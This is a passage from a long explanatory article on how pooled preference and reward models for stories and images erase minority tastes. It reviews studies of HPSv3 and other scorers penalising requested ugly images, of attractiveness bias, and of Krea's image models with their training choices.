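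At least some of what the rubric misses can be put into words. The researchers had a language model describe each story in 60 words without showing it the readers' votes, then trained a model on the descriptions alone. That model reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full texts of the same stories. The descriptions therefore preserved about three quarters of the full-text model's advantage over the rubric.

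Upvotes also depend on factors other than taste, so a developer who trains on raw upvotes is partly training on how early stories were posted. Posting time and a story's position in the thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the text did. Accounting for both reduced the full model's advantage over the rubric from 0.097 to 0.037, although the advantage stayed between 0.057 and 0.089 in comparisons limited to stories with similar posting order.

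### Why the gap grows with the number of judges

Across 28 tasks, the full model's lead over the rubric tends to be larger when more people contribute to the judgment (rank correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this to what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which members of a group learn by taking part and can't fully write down. On this view, a large readership has a real common taste that no rubric expresses.

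The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The number of judges largely depends on the kind of judgment, since one editor picks a contest winner and a crowd votes. In community tasks, the number of people who upvoted or followed a work also determines whether it counts as a success. The examined properties of the judging process explain only about 15 percent of the variation between tasks.

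Disagreement between groups can also look like a taste that nobody can put into words. A single rubric fitted to all four writing and book forums reached an AUC of 0.606, while the same criteria reached 0.837 when weighted for r/books alone. Separate weights also improved the results for each of the nine forums in the two moderation tasks. Much of the taste that had seemed impossible to state was a difference between communities in which of the stated criteria mattered to them.

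This explanation did not hold for story upvotes. Separate rubrics for nine genre tags did slightly worse than a single rubric, perhaps because each had less data. But genre tags are only a rough guide to readers' tastes, since two people who both read horror can want very different stories.

### Where personal taste goes

The study shows that some taste is shared, but it does not measure how much is personal. Personal taste is part of ε, and separating it from noise requires individual judgments, which the researchers had only for peer review. They randomly split each paper's reviewers into two halves and found a rank correlation of 0.54 between the halves' average scores. These reviewers shared a standard but still differed a good deal, because of personal taste, noise or both.

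A high AUC shows that a model can predict the overall vote, which is possible even when many readers disagree with the result. Suppose 70 of every 100 readers always prefer fast stories with a twist and the other 30 always prefer slow, atmospheric ones. The fast story wins every vote between the two, so a model could predict every result and still be wrong about 30% of readers.

Vote totals can also hide polarizing works. Reddit subtracts downvotes from upvotes, so a story with 60 upvotes and 52 downvotes has a score of 8 and counts as unsuccessful on r/WritingPrompts. The dataset treats it the same as a story with 8 upvotes and no downvotes.

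Judges can share a standard even when the AUC is low. For the Wigleaf Top 50, the unsuccessful stories had all reached the same expert longlist, so the model had to distinguish very good stories from slightly better ones. Any standard the editors shared would already have excluded many weaker stories.

### Benchmarks with one right answer

Researchers also test reward models on comparisons collected for that purpose. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, in genres from poetry to advertising. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that raters would have to judge creativity, style and emotional effect.

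Eleven raters scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish. The benchmark included a pair of texts only if at least two of three raters favored the same one and the scores differed by at least one point. When two raters outvoted a third, their choice could become the correct answer, and a model that agreed with the third rater lost a point. The raters had trained together for eight hours and discussed their disagreements on 50 practice examples, which probably produced some of the agreement.

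Three raters are too few to establish what most readers prefer. Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer one text and 40 percent the other. If every rater must choose, 72 percent of randomly chosen panels of three would split, and 35 percent would choose the less popular text by majority vote. The rule about score differences probably removes many such pairs, which makes the remaining answers more reliable but also makes readers look more alike than they are.

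Four standard reward models averaged 52.7 percent on the benchmark, barely better than guessing. The widely quoted 81.8 percent is the English score of one model that writes out its reasoning before it decides. That model scored 73.3 percent in Chinese, and the three reasoning reward models averaged about 65 percent across both languages. The 52.7 percent may be slightly wrong, because two of the four standard models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

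*Beyond Correctness* concludes that standard reward models mostly learn to detect errors and that judging style may require explicit reasoning. The conclusion about errors is plausible, since reward models reach 95 percent on an older benchmark that emphasizes safety, facts and following instructions. But the need for reasoning is doubtful. General-purpose language models averaged only 53.9 percent as judges, and those built to reason did no better than the others. When Fein and colleagues trained reward models on stories from r/WritingPrompts, accuracy was as high as 78 percent without written reasoning and 72 percent with it. Still, the best model in *Beyond Correctness* reached 81.8 percent, which shows that its raters had a standard that a model can predict.

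*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test called StoryRMB. Each of its 1,133 human-verified items has a prompt, one chosen story and three rejected ones. The best existing reward model picked the chosen story 66.3 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent, so this is a better result than 66.3 percent on pairs. It would correspond to about 86 percent on pairs if the model's errors fell evenly on the three rejected stories and its choices followed the extension of Bradley-Terry to several options.

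The researchers then collected about 100,000 preference pairs and trained a reward model, StoryReward, which beat much larger models on StoryRMB. When it chose among several generated stories, it generally picked ones that better matched human preferences. The benchmark counts only one story per prompt as correct, so a model that perfectly predicted a reader with a different favorite would lose points. *LiteraryTaste* also uses majority labels to model the collective taste of its sixty readers. Keeping every reader's answer would show how many readers each prediction gets wrong.

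### From predicting taste to training on it

A generator should not necessarily learn to maximize a shared standard just because a model can predict it. Spangher and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with their full model to future work. Fein and colleagues came closer to testing this step. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on 43,827 pairs of human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, using upvotes to decide the winner. To make the labels reliable, they dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They also required the winner to have been posted later, so that its lead could not come from extra time online. The training data therefore excluded close contests, where readers may have been most divided.

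The reward model matched the votes on 78 percent of new pairs, compared with 73 percent for the best general-purpose model tested. It then ranked 64 stories from GPT-4.1 and 64 from GPT-4o for each of 40 prompts, and people compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked one. Between 10 and 13 people judged each pair, and they chose the higher-ranked story only 56.4 percent of the time.

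The reward model may have transferred poorly to machine-written stories, the people may have disagreed about which story was better, or both. The model also scored between 47 and 54 percent on four of five outside benchmarks, which mostly compare edited drafts of machine-written text, and 67 percent on the fifth.

Training could magnify even this slight preference, as in the earlier examples. With β at 0.1, a generator that started out writing both kinds of story equally often would end up writing the favored kind about 13 times as often as the other, even though 44 percent of the choices favored the other kind.

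A developer also has to decide whose shared standard to use. Spangher and colleagues studied 2,202 academic papers and found that the criteria that predicted selection by experts agreed only moderately with those that predicted citations (rank correlation 0.47). Standards also change over time. A model trained on jokes posted up to 2018 did worse on jokes from 2019 and 2020 than one trained on all years (AUC 0.741 versus 0.783), though it also had less training data.

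These results give more support for using a shared score to discard weak drafts than for using it to find the best one. In the earlier example, the pooled scores of conventional story A and polarizing story B differ by only 0.20, so a lenient cutoff would keep both. The developer could then choose between them using what it knows about the reader.

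## Images that are meant to be ugly: what pooled image scores penalize

Using a shared score to discard weak drafts is safe only if the score distinguishes botched pictures from those meant to be blurred, garish or bleak. Artists often want such pictures. The Dadaists used ugliness to confront the First World War, and many people found Fauvist painting unattractive before it won recognition. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators make deliberately ugly pictures on request and whether reward models recognize them. They first published many of the results in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025).

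### Asking for a bad picture

The researchers took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly chose two to four visual qualities, such as lighting, sharpness or emotion, and had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for a bad version of each. One rewritten caption was for a blurry, noisy, flat picture of a pizza. Ten generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption.

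A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, judged which of the two pictures fitted the altered request better. A generator counted as complying if the model preferred its second picture, even narrowly. To check the model, the researchers had 18 people label 40 images. The model's judgments matched their labels 92 percent of the time without ties, and 85 percent of the time when a tie counted as a failure.

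| Generator | How its developer tuned it | Complied | Change in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Closed model from Google | 99% | −9.4 |
| Flux Krea | To one team's taste | 78% | −4.4 |
| PrefFlux | Flux Dev, trained further to follow complex prompts | 60% | −2.8 |
| Flux Dev | Base version, probably already tuned for looks | 56% | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux | Flux Dev, trained further on HPSv2.1 and a text-matching score | 36% | −1.1 |
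| SD3.5-GenEval | Stable Diffusion 3.5, trained further to follow prompts | 72% | −4.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base version | 71% | −5.2 |
| SD3.5-PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3.5, trained further on PickScore | 69% | −2.8 |
| SDXL | Base version | 72% | −4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | SDXL family, tuned for looks | 58% | −4.2 |

PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are pooled reward models for pictures. For the last column, the researchers scored both pictures against the plain caption, so a large drop means that the second picture looks worse by conventional standards.

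DanceFlux complied only 36 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the model it came from. When the researchers gave it a picture that Nano Banana had already made ugly and asked it to keep the picture ugly, it cleaned the picture up and raised its HPSv3 score by 3.1 points. Flux Krea, whose developer rejects averaged preferences as a compromise that pleases nobody, also cleaned the picture up but raised the score less, by 2.2 points.

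The result for PickScore is less clear. Training on it lowered compliance by only 2 points, which could easily be chance, but it nearly halved the drop in the HPSv3 score. The generator still moved in the requested direction about as often, but not as far. Nano Banana's 99 percent compliance shows that a generator from 2025 could follow the requests.

### Scoring the picture that ignored the request

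The researchers also gave several reward models each pair of pictures and the altered request. They count seven reward models, but two of these, CLIP and BLIP, only measure how well a picture matches a text and were not trained on people's preferences. The results also include the original HPS.

| Scoring model | What it learned from | Gave the requested picture the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Pictures and their texts | 96.5% |
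| CLIP | Pictures and their texts | 91.3% |
| PickScore | People's choices | 85.1% |
| HPS | People's choices | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | People's choices | 76.2% |
| MPS | People's choices | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | People's choices | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | People's choices | 38.1% |

HPSv3 scored the wrong picture higher 62 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The requests can't have been too complicated, since CLIP and BLIP, both small, older models, nearly always scored the right picture higher.

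Each version of HPS did worse on this test than the one before, although the newer versions predict raters' choices better. On the HPSv3 developers' test set, the original HPS predicted 63.8 percent of choices and HPSv3 predicted 76.9 percent. PickScore did much better at recognizing the requested picture. It was trained on choices made by users of image generators rather than hired raters, and people who ask for something odd may be more likely to pick the picture that shows it.

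HPSv3 did even worse with angry faces. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces, then edited them to look angry, afraid or sad while trying to leave everything else unchanged. HPSv3 scored the happy version higher 81 percent of the time when the prompt specified anger, 68 percent when it specified fear and 56 percent when it specified sadness. One face scored 14.6 when happy, 12.8 when sad, 11.4 when angry and 10.6 when afraid.

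The researchers also used 2,928 real photographs that deliberately break the usual rules. HPSv3 scored clean pictures that didn't fit the request 5.9 points higher than pictures that did. If a generator initially made both kinds equally often, training on that gap with β = 1 would lead it to make about 365 of the clean pictures for each one that fit the request.

Famous paintings also score badly. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23 from HPSv3 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* got 1.73, although the researchers supplied a factual caption for each. Polished AI pictures typically score 10 to 15, and Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1. About 10,000 artworks from the LAPIS dataset also scored well below AI pictures, and some reward models ranked them below even pictures from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

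The paintings are weaker evidence than the pairs, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. HPSv3 was also trained on far more photographs and AI pictures than paintings. A developer who used HPSv3 to reward a generator for imitating Munch would compare pictures made from the same prompt, and we can't tell from *The Scream*'s score alone which of those pictures would score highest.

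In the final test, the researchers asked for pictures that criticize war, pollution, inequality and other social problems. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture above Flux Krea's in all 20 pairs. For one anti-war prompt, DanceFlux made a clean picture with a warm or even happy feeling, which scored 15.0, the highest of five generators. The researchers decided not to measure how critical the pictures were because they thought no objective measure was possible, so readers have to judge for themselves whether the pictures still convey the criticism.

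### How disagreement disappears before training

To choose raters for *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of pictures. The artists reached 80 percent agreement with one another. Other candidates had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 random pairs.

This test keeps out careless people, but also some careful people whose tastes differ from the artists'. A candidate who agrees with the artists on 90 percent of all pairs has a 96 percent chance of passing, while one who agrees on 70 percent has a 24 percent chance.

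Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the winner was above 95 percent. They don't define confidence exactly, but it isn't just the share of raters who agreed, because in one example 8 of 9 raters agreed and the confidence was 98 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, they give an agreement threshold of 90 percent.

Suppose the rule allows one dissenter. The chance that a pair survives then depends on how much the wider population agrees about it:

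| Split in the population | Survives with 9 raters | Survives with 19 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 93% | 75% |
| 75 to 25 | 30% | 3% |
| 55 to 45 | 5% | about 0.02% |

The last row is close to the split between stories A and B in the earlier example, so the developer would almost always discard that pair. When a 75–25 pair is kept, its label is nearly always the majority's choice, and the reward model gets no information about the quarter of people who would have chosen differently.

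The rule applied to 652,000 of about 1.52 million training pairs, less than half. The developers used a separate filtering model to select another 250,000 from an older dataset. They did not apply the rule to the other 620,000, which were choices from Midjourney and two public datasets. The rule is therefore only part of the reason HPSv3 penalizes ugly pictures.

The instructions to raters probably matter too. Ma and colleagues told them to consider detail, artistry and aesthetics, not only how well the picture matched the text. A rater following these instructions could reasonably choose a beautiful picture over one that fitted the request better.

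HPSv3 is technically a distributional reward model, since it predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each picture. The standard deviation is meant to handle unreliable labels, and adding it raised accuracy on the HPSv3 test set from 76.3 to 76.9 percent. But the model was trained on pairs that almost everyone agreed on, so it can't learn much from them about divided opinion.

### A score that never sees the request

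The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor affects generators at an earlier stage. It predicts from the picture alone, without any prompt, how people would rate it from 1 to 10. Stability AI pretrained early versions of its Stable Diffusion generator on pictures selected with this score. The generator can't learn from pictures that the filter removes, whatever users later ask for.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. They traced its training data to three collections totaling 428,632 pictures. About 60 percent were photographs from an English-language contest website, with an average of 210 votes each. Most of the rest were AI pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom gave 87 percent of the ratings. The last collection had only 18 raters. The typical picture in the two smaller collections had a single rating,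 which cannot show whether people disagreed about it.

The researchers who collected the contest photographs kept the full spread of votes and found that photographs with more disagreement tended to be "non-conventional", for example because they used a technique in an innovative way. The predictor's developer trained on the averages instead, so a photograph that everyone rates 5 counts the same as one that half the voters rate 1 and half rate 9. According to Goree (2025), the usual benchmark for such predictors further reduces each average to a label of high or low.

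Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, a common threshold for high quality. All were by Western or Japanese artists or makers, and most were paintings, prints or photographs. But many of the museum's pictures show objects such as armor and pottery, and the predictor may simply give higher scores to flat, realistic images than to photographs of objects.

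The researchers' second test avoids this problem because it compares paintings with one another. They scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art:

| Artist or genre | Works | Scored 6.5 or higher | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edouard Cortès, painter of Paris streets | 214 | 208 | 7.09 |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 693 | 5.90 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 5.51 |
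| Andy Warhol | 107 | 0 | 5.22 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 5.17 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 4.94 |

None of the abstract paintings scored as high as 6. Many people prefer realistic street scenes to abstract art, so these scores may be a fair estimate of the average rating. But a developer who keeps only pictures that score above 6.5 removes nearly everything an admirer of Picasso or Dalí would look for.

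Ma and colleagues noticed that the public predictor is strongly biased toward oil paintings, so they retrained it before using it to choose photographs for HPSv3. They kept the highest-scoring tenth in each category, so HPSv3's examples of excellent photographs were also selected by an aesthetic filter.

### Attractive faces and better pictures

Raters sometimes judge what a picture shows instead of how good the picture is. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive each face was.

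Participants tended to rank attractive faces higher, even when comparing two real photographs. The effect was weaker but persisted when the instructions asked about image quality. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so some may have rated a face as more attractive because they had just ranked it highly.

Mannering and colleagues then used these choices to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, which work like Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. When they matched attractive AI faces against less attractive real ones, the AI faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The researchers chose these match-ups to show what could happen, so the 124-point lead does not measure how distorted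 any existing leaderboard is.

To test whether reward models had the same tendency, the researchers edited 40 facial traits one at a time, producing 16,000 pictures. They gave every picture the same neutral caption and measured the correlation between score and edit strength for each trait. The correlation with attractiveness was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, and no other trait had a stronger correlation in any of these models. For ImageReward it was only 0.30, perhaps because its raters were told to judge fidelity and how well the picture matched the text.

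Editing a face to make it more attractive may also change the quality of the picture. Two sets of real photographs avoid this problem, and on them the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 score was 0.35. That is still a clear link, but attractiveness would explain only about 12 percent of the variation in scores.

PickScore did fairly well at recognizing ugly pictures that someone had asked for, but its scores are among the most strongly linked to attractiveness, so a reward model can easily pass one test of this kind and fail another.

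The researchers also asked three generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and repeatedly adjusted the random noise each generator started from, so that the finished picture would score higher on the reward model HPSv2.1. A separate model rated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1. PixArt-α initially followed the request, with an average rating of 0.15, but after 20 steps of adjustment the average rose to 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. In a smaller test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and most of the faces that changed age became younger.

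This bias is fairly easy to reduce once a developer knows about it. Mannering and colleagues corrected each score for how attractive the face was, while keeping the new scores close to the old ones. For HPSv3 scores of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. But the correction requires a model that predicts attractiveness, and a developer would need a similar model for every other trait that raters favor without meaning to.

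### Ignored requests and unusual tastes

A generator needs some default, and someone who asks only for a dog in a park probably wants a sharp, well-lit picture. A pooled score is a sensible way to choose that default. Guo and colleagues accept that people have an average preference, but object when it overrides what a user has asked for. They write on their project page that "instruction fidelity should take priority over generalized aesthetic preference".

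Most raters quite possibly dislike the intentionally ugly pictures in these experiments, too, so HPSv3 could be predicting their choices correctly when it prefers the clean picture. Guo and colleagues can't rule this out, because their 18 participants judged which picture matched the request, not which one they liked. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, makes a similar point with a thought experiment. A reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have given Manet's *Olympia* a low score, accurately reflecting the taste of the people who supplied its data.

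Much of the evidence, including the generators' compliance rates, HPSv3's 38 percent, and the results for angry and unattractive faces, concerns ignored instructions rather than unusual tastes. A person with ordinary taste might need a blurry picture to test a camera app or a frightened face for a safety leaflet, and these systems would fail them too. A developer could fix much of this without knowing anyone's taste by separately scoring how well the picture matches the request, as BLIP does. These failures still hurt readers with minority tastes more, because asking is often their only way to get something other than the default.

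The WikiArt audit is better evidence about taste, because no user request was involved and the predictor still gave low scores to kinds of painting that many people admire. Developers remove disagreement by averaging votes or dropping contested pairs. Both methods hide a minority's opinion from the reward model, which matters whether or not generators follow instructions. None of these studies asked people with unusual tastes to choose between high-scoring and low-scoring pictures, so they don't show how much worse off those people are.

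Guo and colleagues recommend letting users decide how strongly general preferences should affect their pictures and collecting choices from more diverse raters. More diverse raters would make little difference if developers kept discarding the pairs that raters disagreed about.

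## Krea's image models: choosing one taste, then offering many

Krea makes AI image tools for designers and artists. In July 2025 it released FLUX.1 Krea, or Flux Krea, in collaboration with Black Forest Labs, the developer of the Flux generators. Flux Krea made ugly pictures on request more often than Flux Dev did. The team that built it did not want more diverse raters on matters of taste. In 2026 Krea released Krea 2, which it designed to cover many styles and let users choose among them.

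### Why mixing two tastes can please nobody

The team wanted FLUX.1 Krea to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and bright colors. In a release post quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), they blamed the look partly on biased aesthetic scorers and partly on mixing tastes. They accepted that more varied data helps with text, anatomy and following the prompt, where there is a right answer, but thought mixing was "almost adversarial" for aesthetics.

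Krea gives the example of one user who loves high fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A developer could easily train a model to please either of them, but merging their choices produces a preference "not biased enough to make either party happy".

Some invented numbers show when this happens. Suppose the photography lover values a fashion photograph at 4 and a minimalist drawing at 0, the drawing lover values them the other way round, and both value a glossy picture at 2.5. When the developer pools their choices, the glossy picture wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each of the others, so it scores 0.21 higher than either. With β at 0.1, a generator that first made all three equally often would end up making the glossy one 81 percent of the time.

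| Design | Average value to photography lover | Average value to drawing lover | Average for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator, pooled choices | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| One generator, photography lover's choices | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| A generator for each user | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Pooling the two users' choices produces a compromise that is nobody's favorite, but training on the photography lover's choices alone is worse for the two on average. Training on one user's choices makes sense if the drawing lover can use a different model, or if the developer only wants to serve people who share its taste. *The rise of opinionated models* predicts that developers will release more models with a distinct taste, and that animation studios will train their own. Until someone trains a model for minimalist drawings, the drawing lover is better off with the compromise.

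### How FLUX.1 Krea learned one taste

According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of the team's method, pretraining should cover as many styles and subjects as possible and include bad pictures. The developer then narrows the model towards a chosen look.

Black Forest Labs supplied a raw base model with 12 billion parameters. Krea fine-tuned it on selected pictures and then trained it on preferences using its own method, TPO, according to *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model*. *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human* reports that the people who labeled the preferences understood the project's aesthetic goals. The team found that fewer than 1 million very good samples were enough for a large improvement. More data made the results more stable, but careful selection mattered most.

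The published evaluation is limited. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the release announcement, reports that the model matched the company's closed FLUX1.1 Pro in human preference tests, but gives no scores or information about the raters. If the raters were a general sample, the test measured how well a deliberately opinionated model pleased the consensus reader, which was not Krea's goal.

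*the rise of opinionated models* includes a small test. A language model described three photographs, and FLUX.1 Krea and an OpenAI generator each made a picture from every description. OpenAI's picture of a cat on a cabinet followed the description more closely, but the writer preferred Krea's. The writer found the AI look only in OpenAI's pictures. This is one person's opinion of three pairs, and nothing suggests that the comparison was blind.

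FLUX.1 Krea beat Flux Dev in Guo and colleagues' test, which is better evidence that the model can avoid the conventional look. The result doesn't show that training on one taste was the reason, because Krea also started from a different base model and changed the training pictures, and either change could explain the lead.

### Keeping blurry pictures in the training data

By 2026, Krea wanted its tools to feel "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained". *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built a model for people who are still exploring what they want. The report is unusually detailed about the training steps, but it is a company's account of its own product.

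The Krea 2 team started with billions of pictures and removed duplicates, pictures too complex to learn at low resolution, and pictures that caused unwanted artifacts. They argue that ordinary aesthetic filters treat blur as a defect even when an artist intended it. In the conference talk *Training Krea 2*, Lee (2026) gives the example of low-resolution footage from old CRT screens, which some people love but many filters would reject.

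The team did use quality and aesthetic scores in the later, higher-resolution stages, but only to discard extremely poor pictures, not to show the model high-scoring pictures more often. This is close to the lenient cutoff that seemed safest for pooled story scores. How much it protects unusual styles depends on the exact cutoff, which the team doesn't report.

Some of their other filters also affect taste. They excluded AI-generated pictures from pretraining because even a small proportion made the model's output look more like that of other generators. They also removed or reduced pictures that their captioning model repeatedly described badly. In one case, it described a painting but omitted the white wall behind it. A generator trained on many such pictures shows every painting on a white wall, even when the user didn't ask for one.

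In the next stage, the team grouped pictures by visual similarity and sampled across the groups so that common kinds of picture would not crowd out rare ones. This keeps rare styles available but does not make them likely to appear when a user gives a short prompt.

### Back to a single aesthetic score

After this broad start, the team narrowed the model in stages. They fine-tuned separate copies on small, hand-picked sets of attractive pictures, each from one visual domain, then merged the copies into one model. Merging helped less in the later stages because improvements to one copy began to conflict with improvements to others. This resembles Krea's earlier argument about mixing tastes, although the copies differed in the kind of picture they were trained on, not in whose taste they followed.

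Krea then trained the model on preferences, first with a large set of synthetic pairs and then with human choices alone. It collected all the human choices in-house, from people who knew the model's strengths and quirks. Lee said that at this stage the team becomes "more opinionated" about the model it wants.

The team found that ordinary DPO could make both pictures in a pair less likely. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected pictures, so training can reduce the loss by lowering both, as long as the rejected one falls further. If the chosen picture becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the gap still grows by log 5, or about 1.6. The lost probability goes to pictures that no annotator chose. In Krea 2, this drift eventually caused visible artifacts, so the team added a term to the loss to limit it.

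The final stage is reinforcement learning with several rewards. Some are for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding errors such as extra fingers, but the main one is a general aesthetic score. The team considered two ways to learn it from pairs of pictures:

- A Bradley-Terry model is simple and fast, and the order in which the pictures appear can't affect the result.
- A vision-language model looks at both pictures and predicts which one people would prefer. It can reason about the comparison, but takes more computation.

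Krea chose the Bradley-Terry model because it offered the best balance of quality and efficiency for scoring very large numbers of pictures. The other option would not have solved the problem of differing tastes, because neither option uses information about who is looking at the pictures.

So the company that criticized global preferences still trains its generator on one aesthetic score. Lee and colleagues don't specify whether Krea's own staff supplied the choices behind that score. If they did, the contradiction is smaller, because the score would describe the average taste of a small team that Krea picked, much as FLUX.1 Krea did, rather than that of the general public. But a fashion photograph or a minimalist drawing would still get the same score for every user, whichever of them that user likes.

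Krea seems to accept that this kind of training reduces a model's range somewhat. It offers Krea 2 in two sizes, and Cloudflare's product page *Krea 2 Large* describes the larger one as having "softer post-training" and "more flexible" output. Krea also published an early version of the model, called Raw, and recommends it for further training because it is more diverse and easier to change.

### Rewarding variety in the prompt expander

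Much of Krea 2's variety comes from a separate language model, the prompt expander, which rewrites a short request as a long description before passing it to the generator. The generator was trained on detailed captions, so it works better with detailed prompts. If someone types "burning skull", the expander adds details about color, medium and composition.

To train the expander, the team had another language model turn long captions into short requests like those a user might type. The expander then learned to turn the short requests back into long captions. The team also gave it extra examples of artistic imagery and biased it slightly towards photography for requests that call for realism.

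The team then used reinforcement learning to reward expansions that led to good pictures and stayed faithful to the request. An expander trained this way can learn one safe style that always scores well and apply it to everything, so the team added a reward for visual diversity. DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and pictures that look alike have similar embeddings. The reward is higher when the embeddings in a group of pictures are more varied.

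The team tried gradually reducing the weight of this reward during training. Once the weight became too small, the output quickly became less varied, so they kept the reward active throughout. They don't report the weight at which this happened or how much variety disappeared.

Gradually reducing the weight on diversity could have a sudden effect. Suppose four pictures in the safe style have an average quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0, while four varied pictures have an average quality of 0.7 and a diversity of 0.4. If the total reward is quality plus w times diversity, the varied set has the higher reward as long as w is above 0.5. Just below 0.5, training starts to favor the safe set for every prompt with similar numbers.

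This result is evidence that the pictures did not stay varied on their own, even though the developers had carefully preserved variety in the data. But the reward measures only how different the pictures look, and as with stories, that doesn't show that more people are happy with them.

Even so, a user with unusual taste is more likely to find a picture they like in a varied set. If each of four pictures independently has a 10 percent chance of suiting that user, the chance that at least one will is about 34 percent. With four near-copies, it would be little more than 10 percent.

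### Showing the model a style

Users who know what they like can direct Krea 2 more precisely with style references. They supply one or more pictures, and the system applies the style to a new subject. They can set how strongly each reference affects the result, for example to make a picture mostly like a grainy photograph and slightly like a woodcut.

The main technical difficulty is separating style from content. If the reference image shows a horse in watercolor, the user probably wants the watercolor style but not the horse. Examples of the same style applied to different subjects are scarce, so the team developed a method that trains without labeled examples, then did another round of preference training. They have not published the method's details.

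Krea has also added three sliders, each running from −100 to 100, that change how stylized, dense and full of movement a picture is. Users can choose from thousands of moodboards, or train a LoRA, a small add-on to the model, on a few of their own pictures. Another setting controls how much the pictures in a batch differ.

With a reference, the drawing lover from Krea's example doesn't have to make choices to train a reward model or wait for a company to train a model for drawings. Finding one suitable picture may be enough. But *the rise of opinionated models* argues that only enthusiasts and professionals will put in the work that heavy prompting and fine-tuning require, and the same objection applies to references and sliders. Most of the benefit probably goes to people who can recognize and find a style they like, while everyone else gets the default, which the aesthetic score helped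 to shape.

The controls also depend on what Krea chooses to offer. Krea launched Krea 3, a model for fast and precise editing, on October 15, 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (2026). When Krea made it the default image model, its API did not yet support style references. Krea has since removed FLUX.1 Krea from its own product.

### One ranking for many kinds of user

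The only outside measurement in the Krea 2 report is the model's place on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which ranks image generators by people's votes between pairs of pictures. Lee and colleagues put Krea 2 in the top ten and second among independent labs. Krea's release notes put it sixth overall and first among independent labs, perhaps because the ranking had changed. Both results show that many voters like Krea 2's pictures, but they don't measure variety, and they pool the votes of people with different tastes, which Krea had criticized other developers for doing.

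The evidence for variety is mostly a demonstration. Lee showed four very different burning skulls from Krea 2 above four similar orange ones from OpenAI's generator. He said the prompt was one of the examples he likes to use, so it may be unusually favorable. The report calls the style references state of the art without a comparison.

Separate results for different groups of users would be far more informative. A generator that wins 60 percent of votes against a rival could be winning 60 percent in every group, or it could be winning 75 percent among the 70 percent of voters with common tastes and 25 percent among the rest, and the leaderboard would look the same.

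Researchers could form the groups from people's earlier choices instead of their age or nationality. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (2025) introduces a model that can identify users with similar tastes from those choices. A developer could then test the argument behind FLUX.1 Krea by training two versions of the same base model, one on pooled choices and one on choices from people who share a taste. If Krea is right, users with that taste should clearly prefer the second version. Comparing the two versions among all other users would show how much worse the second one is for them.

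A test of Krea 2's controls would need the same people to compare it with a rival twice, once using only short prompts and once using references and sliders, with equal time on each generator. If users with unusual tastes were much happier in the second comparison, the controls would be making up for the single aesthetic score. If only experienced designers were happier, the controls would mainly be helping people who already know how to ask for what they want.

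## Experts and general readers judging the same fiction

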